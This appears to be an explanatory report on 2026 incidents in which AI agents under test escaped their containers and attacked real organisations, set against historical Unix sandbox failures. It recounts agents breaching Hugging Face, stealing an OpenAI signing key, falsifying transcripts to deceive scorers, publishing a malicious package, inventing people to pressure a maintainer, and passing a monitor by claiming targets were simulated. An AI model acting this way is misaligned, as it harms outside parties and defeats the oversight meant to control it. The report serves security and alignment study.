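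On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The credentials would have remained usable until the users or Hugging Face revoked them.

The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return their own files, including credentials for the company's internal systems. Other agents repeated this, and about 11 hours later one of them ran its own commands on a server. These servers processed files from strangers, so they needed strong confinement and as few credentials as possible, but the credentials on one machine gave access to others. Within 13 hours of first running commands, agents had administrator or host-level access in several clusters. In one, they started a privileged container with the host's disk attached. SandboxEscapeBench rates exploiting this misconfiguration among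 its easier tasks.

By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, become root on at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face then cut off their access, but activity had already fallen sharply because many of the agents, including the main organizers, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The outside investigators couldn't find out why those agents stopped.

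Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion run from start to finish by an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

### Control of an OpenAI cluster

Also on 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw in Artifactory to steal its key for signing access tokens. Anyone with this key could create new administrator credentials, so deleting the agents' accounts would not have kept them out. OpenAI would have had to change the key, but it didn't know about the theft.

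The agents left the key and the code for using it in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, which had no known part in stealing the key, found both and became administrators again.

The same day, agents escaped from one of Artifactory's own containers by adapting a published attack on a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They became root on the host, then administrators of its cluster. A patched kernel would have stopped this attack. Running Artifactory in its own virtual machine would at least have required the agents to find another flaw.

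The cluster had access to credentials with broad permissions. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public network entry points that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet, which meant they could now change the boundary that was supposed to contain them.

### How the agents cooperated

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

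The board began with a request for help from an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. PHASEONE10841 later passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more computing budget left. The newer agent became an organizer and sent about a tenth of the board's work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

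The agents shared notes, which made each discovery much more dangerous. One agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files, and within hours hundreds were using it. Ending an agent's run no longer removed what it had learned, because other agents could still read its notes.

The message board also let agents learn from each other's failed runs, whereas an agent working alone could not have learned from its own shutdown. SandboxEscapeBench counts a crash as a failure, but on the board, agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs. One tried to force its container to reset and never reported back, so the others warned each other not to repeat the test. Some agents left scripts that would send information about the scoring process after they had stopped.

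The agents developed rules for working together. An agent could veto a plan or ask the others to hold off, and after a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work. Some agents declined to take part in the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

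Agents also worked together to falsify the record of their actions, to try to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Some replaced the process that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered results. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests, though they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record.

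### How far to trust the inquiry

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events from 26 June through 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That range excluded the first notes in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs, so OpenAI's own account is the main source on these subjects. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings.

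OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

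Over the three visits, the transcripts' coverage of the relevant activity rose from only about 30% in the first sets to a little over 90% in the final set of about 1,300. Nobody could read that much text in the time available, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though copies of it had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

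The count of 1,200 agents is more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers. It comes from a simple text search for transcripts that mention the board, whereas the figure of 700 depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment of what each agent was doing.

Both reports leave out information an outsider would need. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. The investigators said OpenAI clearly instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw in the target software.

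### Missed alerts

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage still didn't understand what the board meant |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
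| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | Staff rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. Responders had already identified the message board and the use of Artifactory to reach other parts of the network, and agents had become administrators the day before. On 5 July, staff repaired a compromised server reasonably well, but then restarted the tests that had compromised it.

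The delay on 19 July also gave agents time to become root on the Artifactory host, which they did almost four hours after the alert. OpenAI had no quick way to stop every run of a given test across the company, and has since begun building one.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have".

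OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight, after improving the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behavior while investigating. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test.

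After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI first contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked.

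### What held

OpenAI's network controls stopped a direct connection even from an agent with root access in its virtual machine. The technical report describes no agent breaking through a hypervisor. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or customer data.

Modal's isolation held as well. According to OpenAI's report, Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Modal has an obvious interest in saying so, but Wijk and colleagues also say the agents didn't need to compromise its infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had revised its account to clarify that the weakness was in a customer's unsecured application. The agents were root in that customer's container and apparently never left it, which they didn't need to do because the container could reach the internet. Cheswick's intruder had done much the same from inside a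 chroot.

Some of Hugging Face's controls limited the damage. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a server's credentials but could not use them to read the cluster's secrets. Another agent's proposed change to a private code repository triggered an automated job that ran the agent's code, but the change never became part of the product. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets.

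### OpenAI's repairs

In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI wiped the compromised machines it had identified, began rebuilding the cluster and blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

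OpenAI also changed the environment in which agents run. It required every research container to run in a microVM. It initially denied all outbound traffic from these environments, then removed Artifactory from them.

The network changes matter more here than the microVMs. At least some of the containers already ran inside virtual machines, and agents reached the internet by misdirecting a service outside the containers. Stronger isolation around each container would have left that route open.

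Removing Artifactory also did more than patching it could. JFrog fixed the flaws, and Willison (2026) counted eight credited to OpenAI in its release notes. But closing known flaws while keeping the service had already helped little in the July rebuild. Once the package proxy is gone, agents can't use it as a message board or a route to the internet, whatever flaws it still has. They also can't install packages that weren't provided in advance.

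OpenAI's longer-term design still includes shared services. High-risk runs are allowed no direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service when a specific task needs it. Other research runs can get live access through that service case by case. To guard against another failure like Artifactory's, OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster, and preventing compromised services from changing either. It also has to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service that agents can still reach.

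OpenAI now also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the staff on call had let a test continue after confirming that its agents were misusing Artifactory.

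## Agent tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's agents had to misdirect Artifactory to reach the internet from their containers. In most of the other incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026, the agents already had internet access, and the people running the tests usually didn't know it.

### An early case

OpenAI reported a small case of this kind in September 2024, in the system card for o1, its first reasoning model. A test asked o1 to break into a program in another container and read a flag, but that container failed to start. o1 scanned the network for it and found that it could reach the Docker service on the host virtual machine. o1 tried to repair the container, then had Docker start a new copy that displayed the flag.

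The mistake resembled giving a container access to Docker's socket, though o1 used the service only to get the flag. OpenAI considered the behavior benign but saw elements of power seeking in it, because o1 gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. Agent tests had broken targets again in 2026, and this time the open route led to other people's computers.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

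After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also examines the first three in much more depth.

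All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

In one test, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag inside the test, then discovered the real company's website and attacked it. It downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account.

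Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. A document in the test mentioned a Python package that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed. The package didn't exist on PyPI, the public site most Python software comes from, so Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It spent most of the session trying to open an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter its owner's live database.

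An unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement, the model broke into a stranger's system, which it mistook for another contestant's target. It stopped after recognizing a real company's name.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then got into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information.

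The seven runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed at the time, and neither did the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords.

### Signs that the targets were real

Mythos 5 noticed early on that PyPI's bot defenses looked like those of the real internet. It wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and unacceptable. One step later, it decided that it was probably in a simulation. It didn't recognize the websites' certificate authorities, and it treated the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

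To find out whether the evidence was really that ambiguous, Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had written this in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the attack, adding clearer evidence that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the upload only when a message said explicitly that the connection led to a live host on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

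The research model used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, then concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It had read 31% of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy of the model read 66% as real.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for it to take part, so adding evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

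The prompt was part of the cause, because a model told that it has no internet access has a reason to explain away any access it finds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction stays correct even if the network is misconfigured, but it can lose its effect over a long run. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

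None of this shows what the models believed. In July, Anthropic said Claude carried out the attacks because it believed its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it was based on what Claude wrote. Tools for reading Mythos 5's internal state weakly suggested that the model had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic calls those results inconclusive.

### Google and Meta

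Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026 during another test run by Irregular, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). A fictional company again shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public code repository in the other two. It reportedly stopped after identifying the companies as real.

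Irregular said the same security problems had led to similar incidents with other labs' models. Sabin also mentions a breach involving Meta, and CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

Accounts differ on how the misunderstanding arose. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that it had left internet access on unintentionally. A source told Sabin that such tests typically had internet access, and that Irregular and the laboratories hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Either way, testing the connection before the first run would have exposed the problem.

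### AISI's open network

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose so they could download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that the Tor traffic looked odd because the agents already had a legitimate connection.

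AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts. The tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted prompt injections for other AI systems. One left notes and accounts on GitHub that later agents used, and Risky Bulletin thought GPT-5.6 Sol had probably found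 them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

No agent escaped its virtual machine or tried to. But mistakes in some prompts led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to catch interference with outsiders during a run.

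AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer limits on network access. The limits will be hard to set because, as with Cowork's allowlist, approving GitHub for downloads may also permit uploads.

### Restrictions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its tests and from everyday internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

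- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that protected some data
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. It withheld the organizations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check its assessment of the impact and severity.

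Here the agents were meant to have web access, and the boundary was a rule about what they could do there. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. That measure doesn't cover everyday use, where an agent often needs the web to do its job.

### Configuration or conduct

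The incidents look alike from outside, but their causes call for different remedies:

| Case | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | The agent's network reached Docker's controls | Keep the controls off that network |
| Irregular's tests | Laboratory and contractor had different expectations about internet access | Agree on the network and test it before each run |
| AISI | Intended access was too broad, with no monitoring designed for it | Limit destinations and monitor during the run |
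| Anthropic's October cases | Agents worked around limits on what they could do online | Enforce limits outside the agent, or remove live access |

These incidents can be read as ordinary configuration errors. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argued after Anthropic's first disclosure that the outcome still depends on security basics from the past three decades. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* also attributes the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to a decision by the model to break out. In July, Anthropic itself called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

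This reading is right about prevention in Irregular's tests, because a sealed network would have stopped all of those attacks, whatever the models were inclined to do. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task can be solved.

AISI's case is harder to explain as a configuration error, because the connection was working as intended. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in about a fifth of its runs there. That rate is a better guide to its behavior on an open network than the handful of incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 runs, because most of those runs may never have had a usable connection. Both figures come from hacking exercises without the usual filters, so neither can be applied to ordinary work.

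Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this conduct "genie behavior". By September, Anthropic had also moved toward the view that the conduct matters more. It now describes two alignment failures, recklessness and biased reasoning that favors whatever lets the task continue.

Differences between models support this view. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic partly blames its own training choices. It had left out of Mythos 5's training some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now calls that decision a mistake.

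In a simulation, a model that says its targets are simulated is correct, so its harmful actions may not predict what it would do to real targets. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, still recommend treating such actions as important evidence. In their simulated version of AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

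Some of the reassuring evidence is also weak. In July, Anthropic was reassured that the research model had decided to stop, because it was the company's newest model. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Gemini's decision to stop may have been more dependable, but nobody has published a similar test of it.

This behavior can also defeat other safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Operators who must leave the network open depend more on such monitors, so the behavior is the greater concern for them. AISI (2026) still holds that a test environment must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves.

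Giving the model a way to end the task addresses both problems and takes little effort. Anthropic reran the research model's session with a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised that using it would carry no penalty. The model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to do the same in January, but its command was broken.

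## Failure patterns that carry over from Unix to agents

Seven failure patterns appear in both the Unix and agent cases. The Unix record is a useful guide to future agent failures only if someone at the end of 2024 could have used it alone to predict the agent failures that followed.

An agent failure counts as a hit if an earlier Unix failure had the same cause and the Unix remedy would also have stopped the agent. It counts as a partial hit if the cause matches but the remedy would not have been enough to stop the agent, and as a miss if no earlier Unix failure had that cause. Unix flaws that became known in 2025 and 2026 don't count.

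| Pattern | Unix case | Agent case | Remedy that worked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking names instead of objects | A setuid program checks one file and opens another | Coding assistants write through a link to a file outside the project | Find the actual object, then check and use that same object | Hit |
| Approved tools that do more than intended | Editors and copying programs start other programs | A rule that allows Python allows any command | Kernel limits on everything the tool starts | Hit |
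| Privileged helpers acting for the confined party | Docker's service creates a privileged container on request | Artifactory fetches web pages for agents without internet access | Check whose authority a request carries, or remove the helper | Hit |
| Authority left inside the jail | Cheswick's intruder attacks other sites over the open network | Claude attacks real companies from a test with an open network | Remove the authority before untrusted code runs | Hit |
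| Settings read before restrictions apply | `rsh` reads a `.profile` that its user can change | Claude Code runs a project's hook before asking about trust | Protect the settings, or read them only after the check | Hit for settings, partial for agents' notes |
| A large interface shared with the host | Kernel flaws let programs out of containers | GPT-5.6-Cyber escapes from an updated virtual machine | Fewer features and faster updates, which help but aren't enough | Partial |
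| Exceptions added for convenience | `rsh` runs scripts without restrictions | Claude Code reruns blocked commands outside the sandbox | Allow no exceptions | Partial |
| None of the seven | None | A monitor accepts a model's written claim that its targets are simulated | Hide the model's reasoning from the monitor, which helps | Miss |

### Names and objects

Setuid programs that approved a file by name could then open a different file under the same name. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes the same mistake throughout the tools of coding agents. Six coding assistants wrote through a link in the project to a file in the user's home directory, and their approval prompts showed only the link's name. Git recognizes a repository by the files inside it, so a rule that protects only directories with the usual name misses repositories with other names. If the harness records only that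 a person approved a request, the agent can also change the file before using the approval.

*AgentLens* (2026) lists two more flaws from this year that let agents read or change files outside their workspace. Anthropic advises developers to resolve links before checking whether a path is inside a shared folder, because a link in the folder can lead out of it.

Commey's remedy resembles one that Garfinkel suggested in 2003, in which a trusted process opens files for the confined program. The agent can't read its workspace, use the network or start programs directly. It sends each request to a broker, which works out the actual file, program or address involved, decides whether to allow the request, and confirms that it has reached the same object before acting. Commey tried 74 attacks, including replays of ten public incidents:

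| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools | 66 |
| Allowlist and a typical command sandbox | 56 |
| Broker | 2 |

The broker held another 14 attacks for a person to decide on. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to an approved address. The broker completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, but only four of seven longer workflows.

Commey chose the attacks and designed the broker around the same idea, so the comparison may overstate how well the broker works. The broker's own flaws are better evidence of how easily programmers confuse names with objects. Commey found eight flaws while building and testing it, and seven were this mistake.

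### Approved tools and privileged helpers

Administrators who approved an editor in the 1980s also approved its shell escape. The filter in rssh missed dangerous options of approved copying programs. Commey describes a similar flaw in a coding agent's allowlist, which permitted a Git command that normally only displays information but has an option that writes files.

The remedy is to restrict what the process can do, instead of restricting tools by name. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. With permission checks bypassed, a shell command could write outside the project in all three. Gemini CLI's separate file tool still refused such writes, but in all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. By default, Codex uses a kernel sandbox, which also covers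 the shell.

A privileged helper is harder to limit because its job is to do things that the confined program can't. Hardy's compiler, Docker's service and Artifactory all acted for someone with fewer rights. Garfinkel warned in 2003 that a service outside a sandbox could fetch forbidden information for a process inside it, and agents did something close to this with Artifactory. OpenAI removed the helper. Anthropic made Cowork's proxy check whose session a request belonged to, which applies Hardy's advice to one service.

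The agent can also be the confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term for an agent with more rights than the person giving it instructions. For example, an employee who can't open the salary database might ask an agent that can to look up a salary. Unix programmers would recognize this problem. The remedy is to make the agent use the employee's rights.

Li and colleagues also apply the term "confused deputy" to prompt injection, in which someone writes a document that misdirects an agent acting with its user's rights. The Unix remedy only partly works here. Hardy's compiler received the name of the debugging file separately from its own instructions, so programmers could attach the user's authority to that name. A model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which words carry the user's authority.

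### Authority inside the sandbox

Closing the network would have stopped the attacks from both Cheswick's chroot and Irregular's tests. The tests therefore count as a correct prediction from Unix experience, even though a Unix expert would have had no reason to predict how Mythos 5 justified its attacks.

OpenAI found a purer example while training the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. An agent had to make a post on a local social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser was running as root, used the browser to change sudo's configuration, and gave itself root access so it could alter the time. Training then rewarded it for succeeding. Since the 1980s, the standard advice has been to give up root before handling anything untrusted, and a browser without root would have prevented this.

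Agents also pass on their authority when they delegate work. Li and colleagues found that in all 45 runs, an agent's assistants could write outside the project if and only if the agent itself could. OpenSSH's developers instead gave the child process fewer rights than its parent.

### Settings and notes

Before applying their restrictions, `rsh` and Claude Code both read a file that someone else might control. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* also lists a Claude Code flaw that could send the user's Anthropic API key to an attacker before the user had accepted the project.

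The problem is harder with agents' notes. At the start of a new session, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all load text from their memory files into the model's input, including text an agent wrote itself. All three also accepted a forged entry in a saved session as though the user had typed it. Li and colleagues don't consider this an exploit by itself, because the forger needs write access to the user's files. But an agent that has read a malicious document may have that access.

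An administrator could make `.profile` read-only because users seldom needed to change it, but an agent needs to be able to write its own notes. The harness can keep the notes separate from the user's instructions and record where they came from, but the model still has to read them, so the Unix pattern only partly carries over to agents.

### Shared interfaces and exceptions

Updating the kernel would have stopped the agents that took over OpenAI's cluster, so that attack alone would count as a hit. The pattern scores lower because of the Trail of Bits test. A Unix expert would have identified the programs that imitate devices as a likely target and advised removing features and installing updates. The engineer had done both, but GPT-5.6-Cyber still escaped from the machine, and the Unix record gave no reason to expect that the escape would take only about 12 hours.

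Coding agents also ask for exceptions in the middle of a task, and a user or another model has to decide, whereas an administrator decided in advance which scripts `rsh` would run without restrictions. Requests during a task weren't new, since Systrace sometimes asked its user about an unfamiliar system call. The Unix advice to allow no exceptions still works, as Claude Code's strict mode shows, but the Unix record includes little about people who approve dozens of requests an hour.

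The reviewing models do follow one Unix principle, Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Li and colleagues sent the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex five kinds of failed response, including malformed answers and dropped connections, and both reviewers blocked the action every time.

### Failures without a Unix counterpart

The table includes only patterns found in both Unix and agents, so the agent failures that Unix escapes did not predict are outside it. For example, Anthropic's transcript monitor and its classifier for Claude Code both let harmful actions pass because they misjudged the model's reasoning or the user's words. Unix filters misidentified files and system calls, but explanations did not affect what they allowed.

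Li and colleagues propose a longer list of five problems for which no operating system defense transfers directly:

- the agent writes its own audit log
- a resumed session trusts whatever it loads
- the agent has no trusted clock
- errors arrive as text that can influence what the agent does next
- the tokens an agent consumes cost money

At least two of these have closer Unix precedents than the list suggests. Watson made systrace and CerbNG record false commands in 2007, and `rsh` trusted a startup file that its user might have changed. The clock problem is also narrower than it sounds. A false date in a note made no difference in 30 runs because the agents checked the computer's clock, but in another test they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.

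### Hindsight

Descriptions such as "a check that covers the wrong thing" could fit almost any security failure, and it is easy to find a matching Unix case afterwards. Seeing the match beforehand seems to have been harder. Anthropic's engineers knew Unix well, yet the company's account of its products uses the heading "Risk we missed" four times. Either the warnings were less obvious than they look now, or the engineers didn't connect them with new code.

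Advice that predates AI agents is the best protection against hindsight bias. The System III manual's warning about `.profile` is from 1980, Hardy's about borrowed authority from 1988, and Garfinkel's about outside services from 2003. Each warning came with a specific change for builders to make. The advice on shared interfaces was less specific, which is another reason to score that pattern lower. But the same literature contains dozens of other warnings, and nobody had to choose in 2024 which ones would matter, so hindsight could still affect which ones are cited.

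A fair test of the Unix record would also count predictions that didn't come true. The record was more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for ranking them. In 2024, a Unix expert would probably have ranked kernel and runc flaws among the most likely ways for agents to leave their containers. But in the main incidents, agents first reached outsiders through a service or connection that their operators had provided. None of the incidents is known to have involved a timing channel or a race in a system call filter, although both have long histories.

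These scores are judgments, because nobody seems to have written down a forecast at the time. If a forecast had to name the failing component to count as a full hit, several hits would become partial ones.

### Escapes that nobody recorded

The Unix and agent records both consist mostly of failures, because a sandbox that holds produces no report. This makes barriers look weaker than they are. The records also omit escapes that nobody noticed, which makes barriers look stronger. OpenAI found much of its models' unauthorized communication only by reviewing their reasoning from past training runs, and Anthropic found its models' attacks on real companies by searching old transcripts.

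Misuse of tools and helpers is more likely to go unrecorded than a kernel attack. A kernel attack often crashes the machine, as several did in the Trail of Bits test. But Anthropic points out that if a planted instruction causes an agent to send data to an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. Lampson had made a similar point about a service that secretly copies its customer's data. Such misuse is therefore probably more common, relative to kernel attacks, than the published cases suggest.

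Contest rules also affect which failures get recorded. In 2026 the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for coding agents, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that entrants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The organizers excluded attacks that persuaded the model without crossing a security boundary, and attacks that needed a mode without permission checks. Many Claude Code sessions start in such a mode, so the contest left out a common way of using the product. Vercel's bounty similarly excluded escapes from the container inside its microVM.

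Studies that count both successes and failures, such as Lin and colleagues' 2018 tests of containers, better show how well barriers work. Few studies of agents report comparable figures, and Li and colleagues state that their study tests whether a boundary exists, not how often attacks succeed.

This bias affects the scores less than it affects any estimate of risk. One documented case is enough to show that a cause can recur in agents, but published escapes cannot show how often a typical agent will escape, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

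### Treating agents like processes

If the failures carry over, the defenses might too. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the model's context (the text it is currently working with) to memory. An operating system has to stay secure even if someone deceives its user, so the harness should stay secure even if someone deceives the model.

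They tested four assistants similar to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that works with a user's files, messages and accounts. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Five of the 16 attacks targeted what a sandbox should protect, such as the agent's code and stored passwords. Another five tested whether the agent kept different users and add-on programs apart:

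| Agent | Confinement | Sandbox attacks that worked | Separation attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None by default | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Restricted runtime for tools | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Nanobot | Optional sandbox, switched on | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | Container around the whole agent | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Sandboxes stopped most of the attacks they were meant to stop, as the comparison with Unix suggests. But a container around NemoClaw did not separate the users inside it. Unix gives each process its own memory, whereas these agents put trusted and untrusted text in one context. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs. None of the four agents does this yet.

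*Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process. The agent receives its task as a command-line argument and its data through standard input. To delegate work, it starts a copy of itself. When its context is nearly full, it replaces itself with a fresh copy that keeps the same process number and any notes it saved. The kernel can therefore schedule, limit or kill an agent like any other process.

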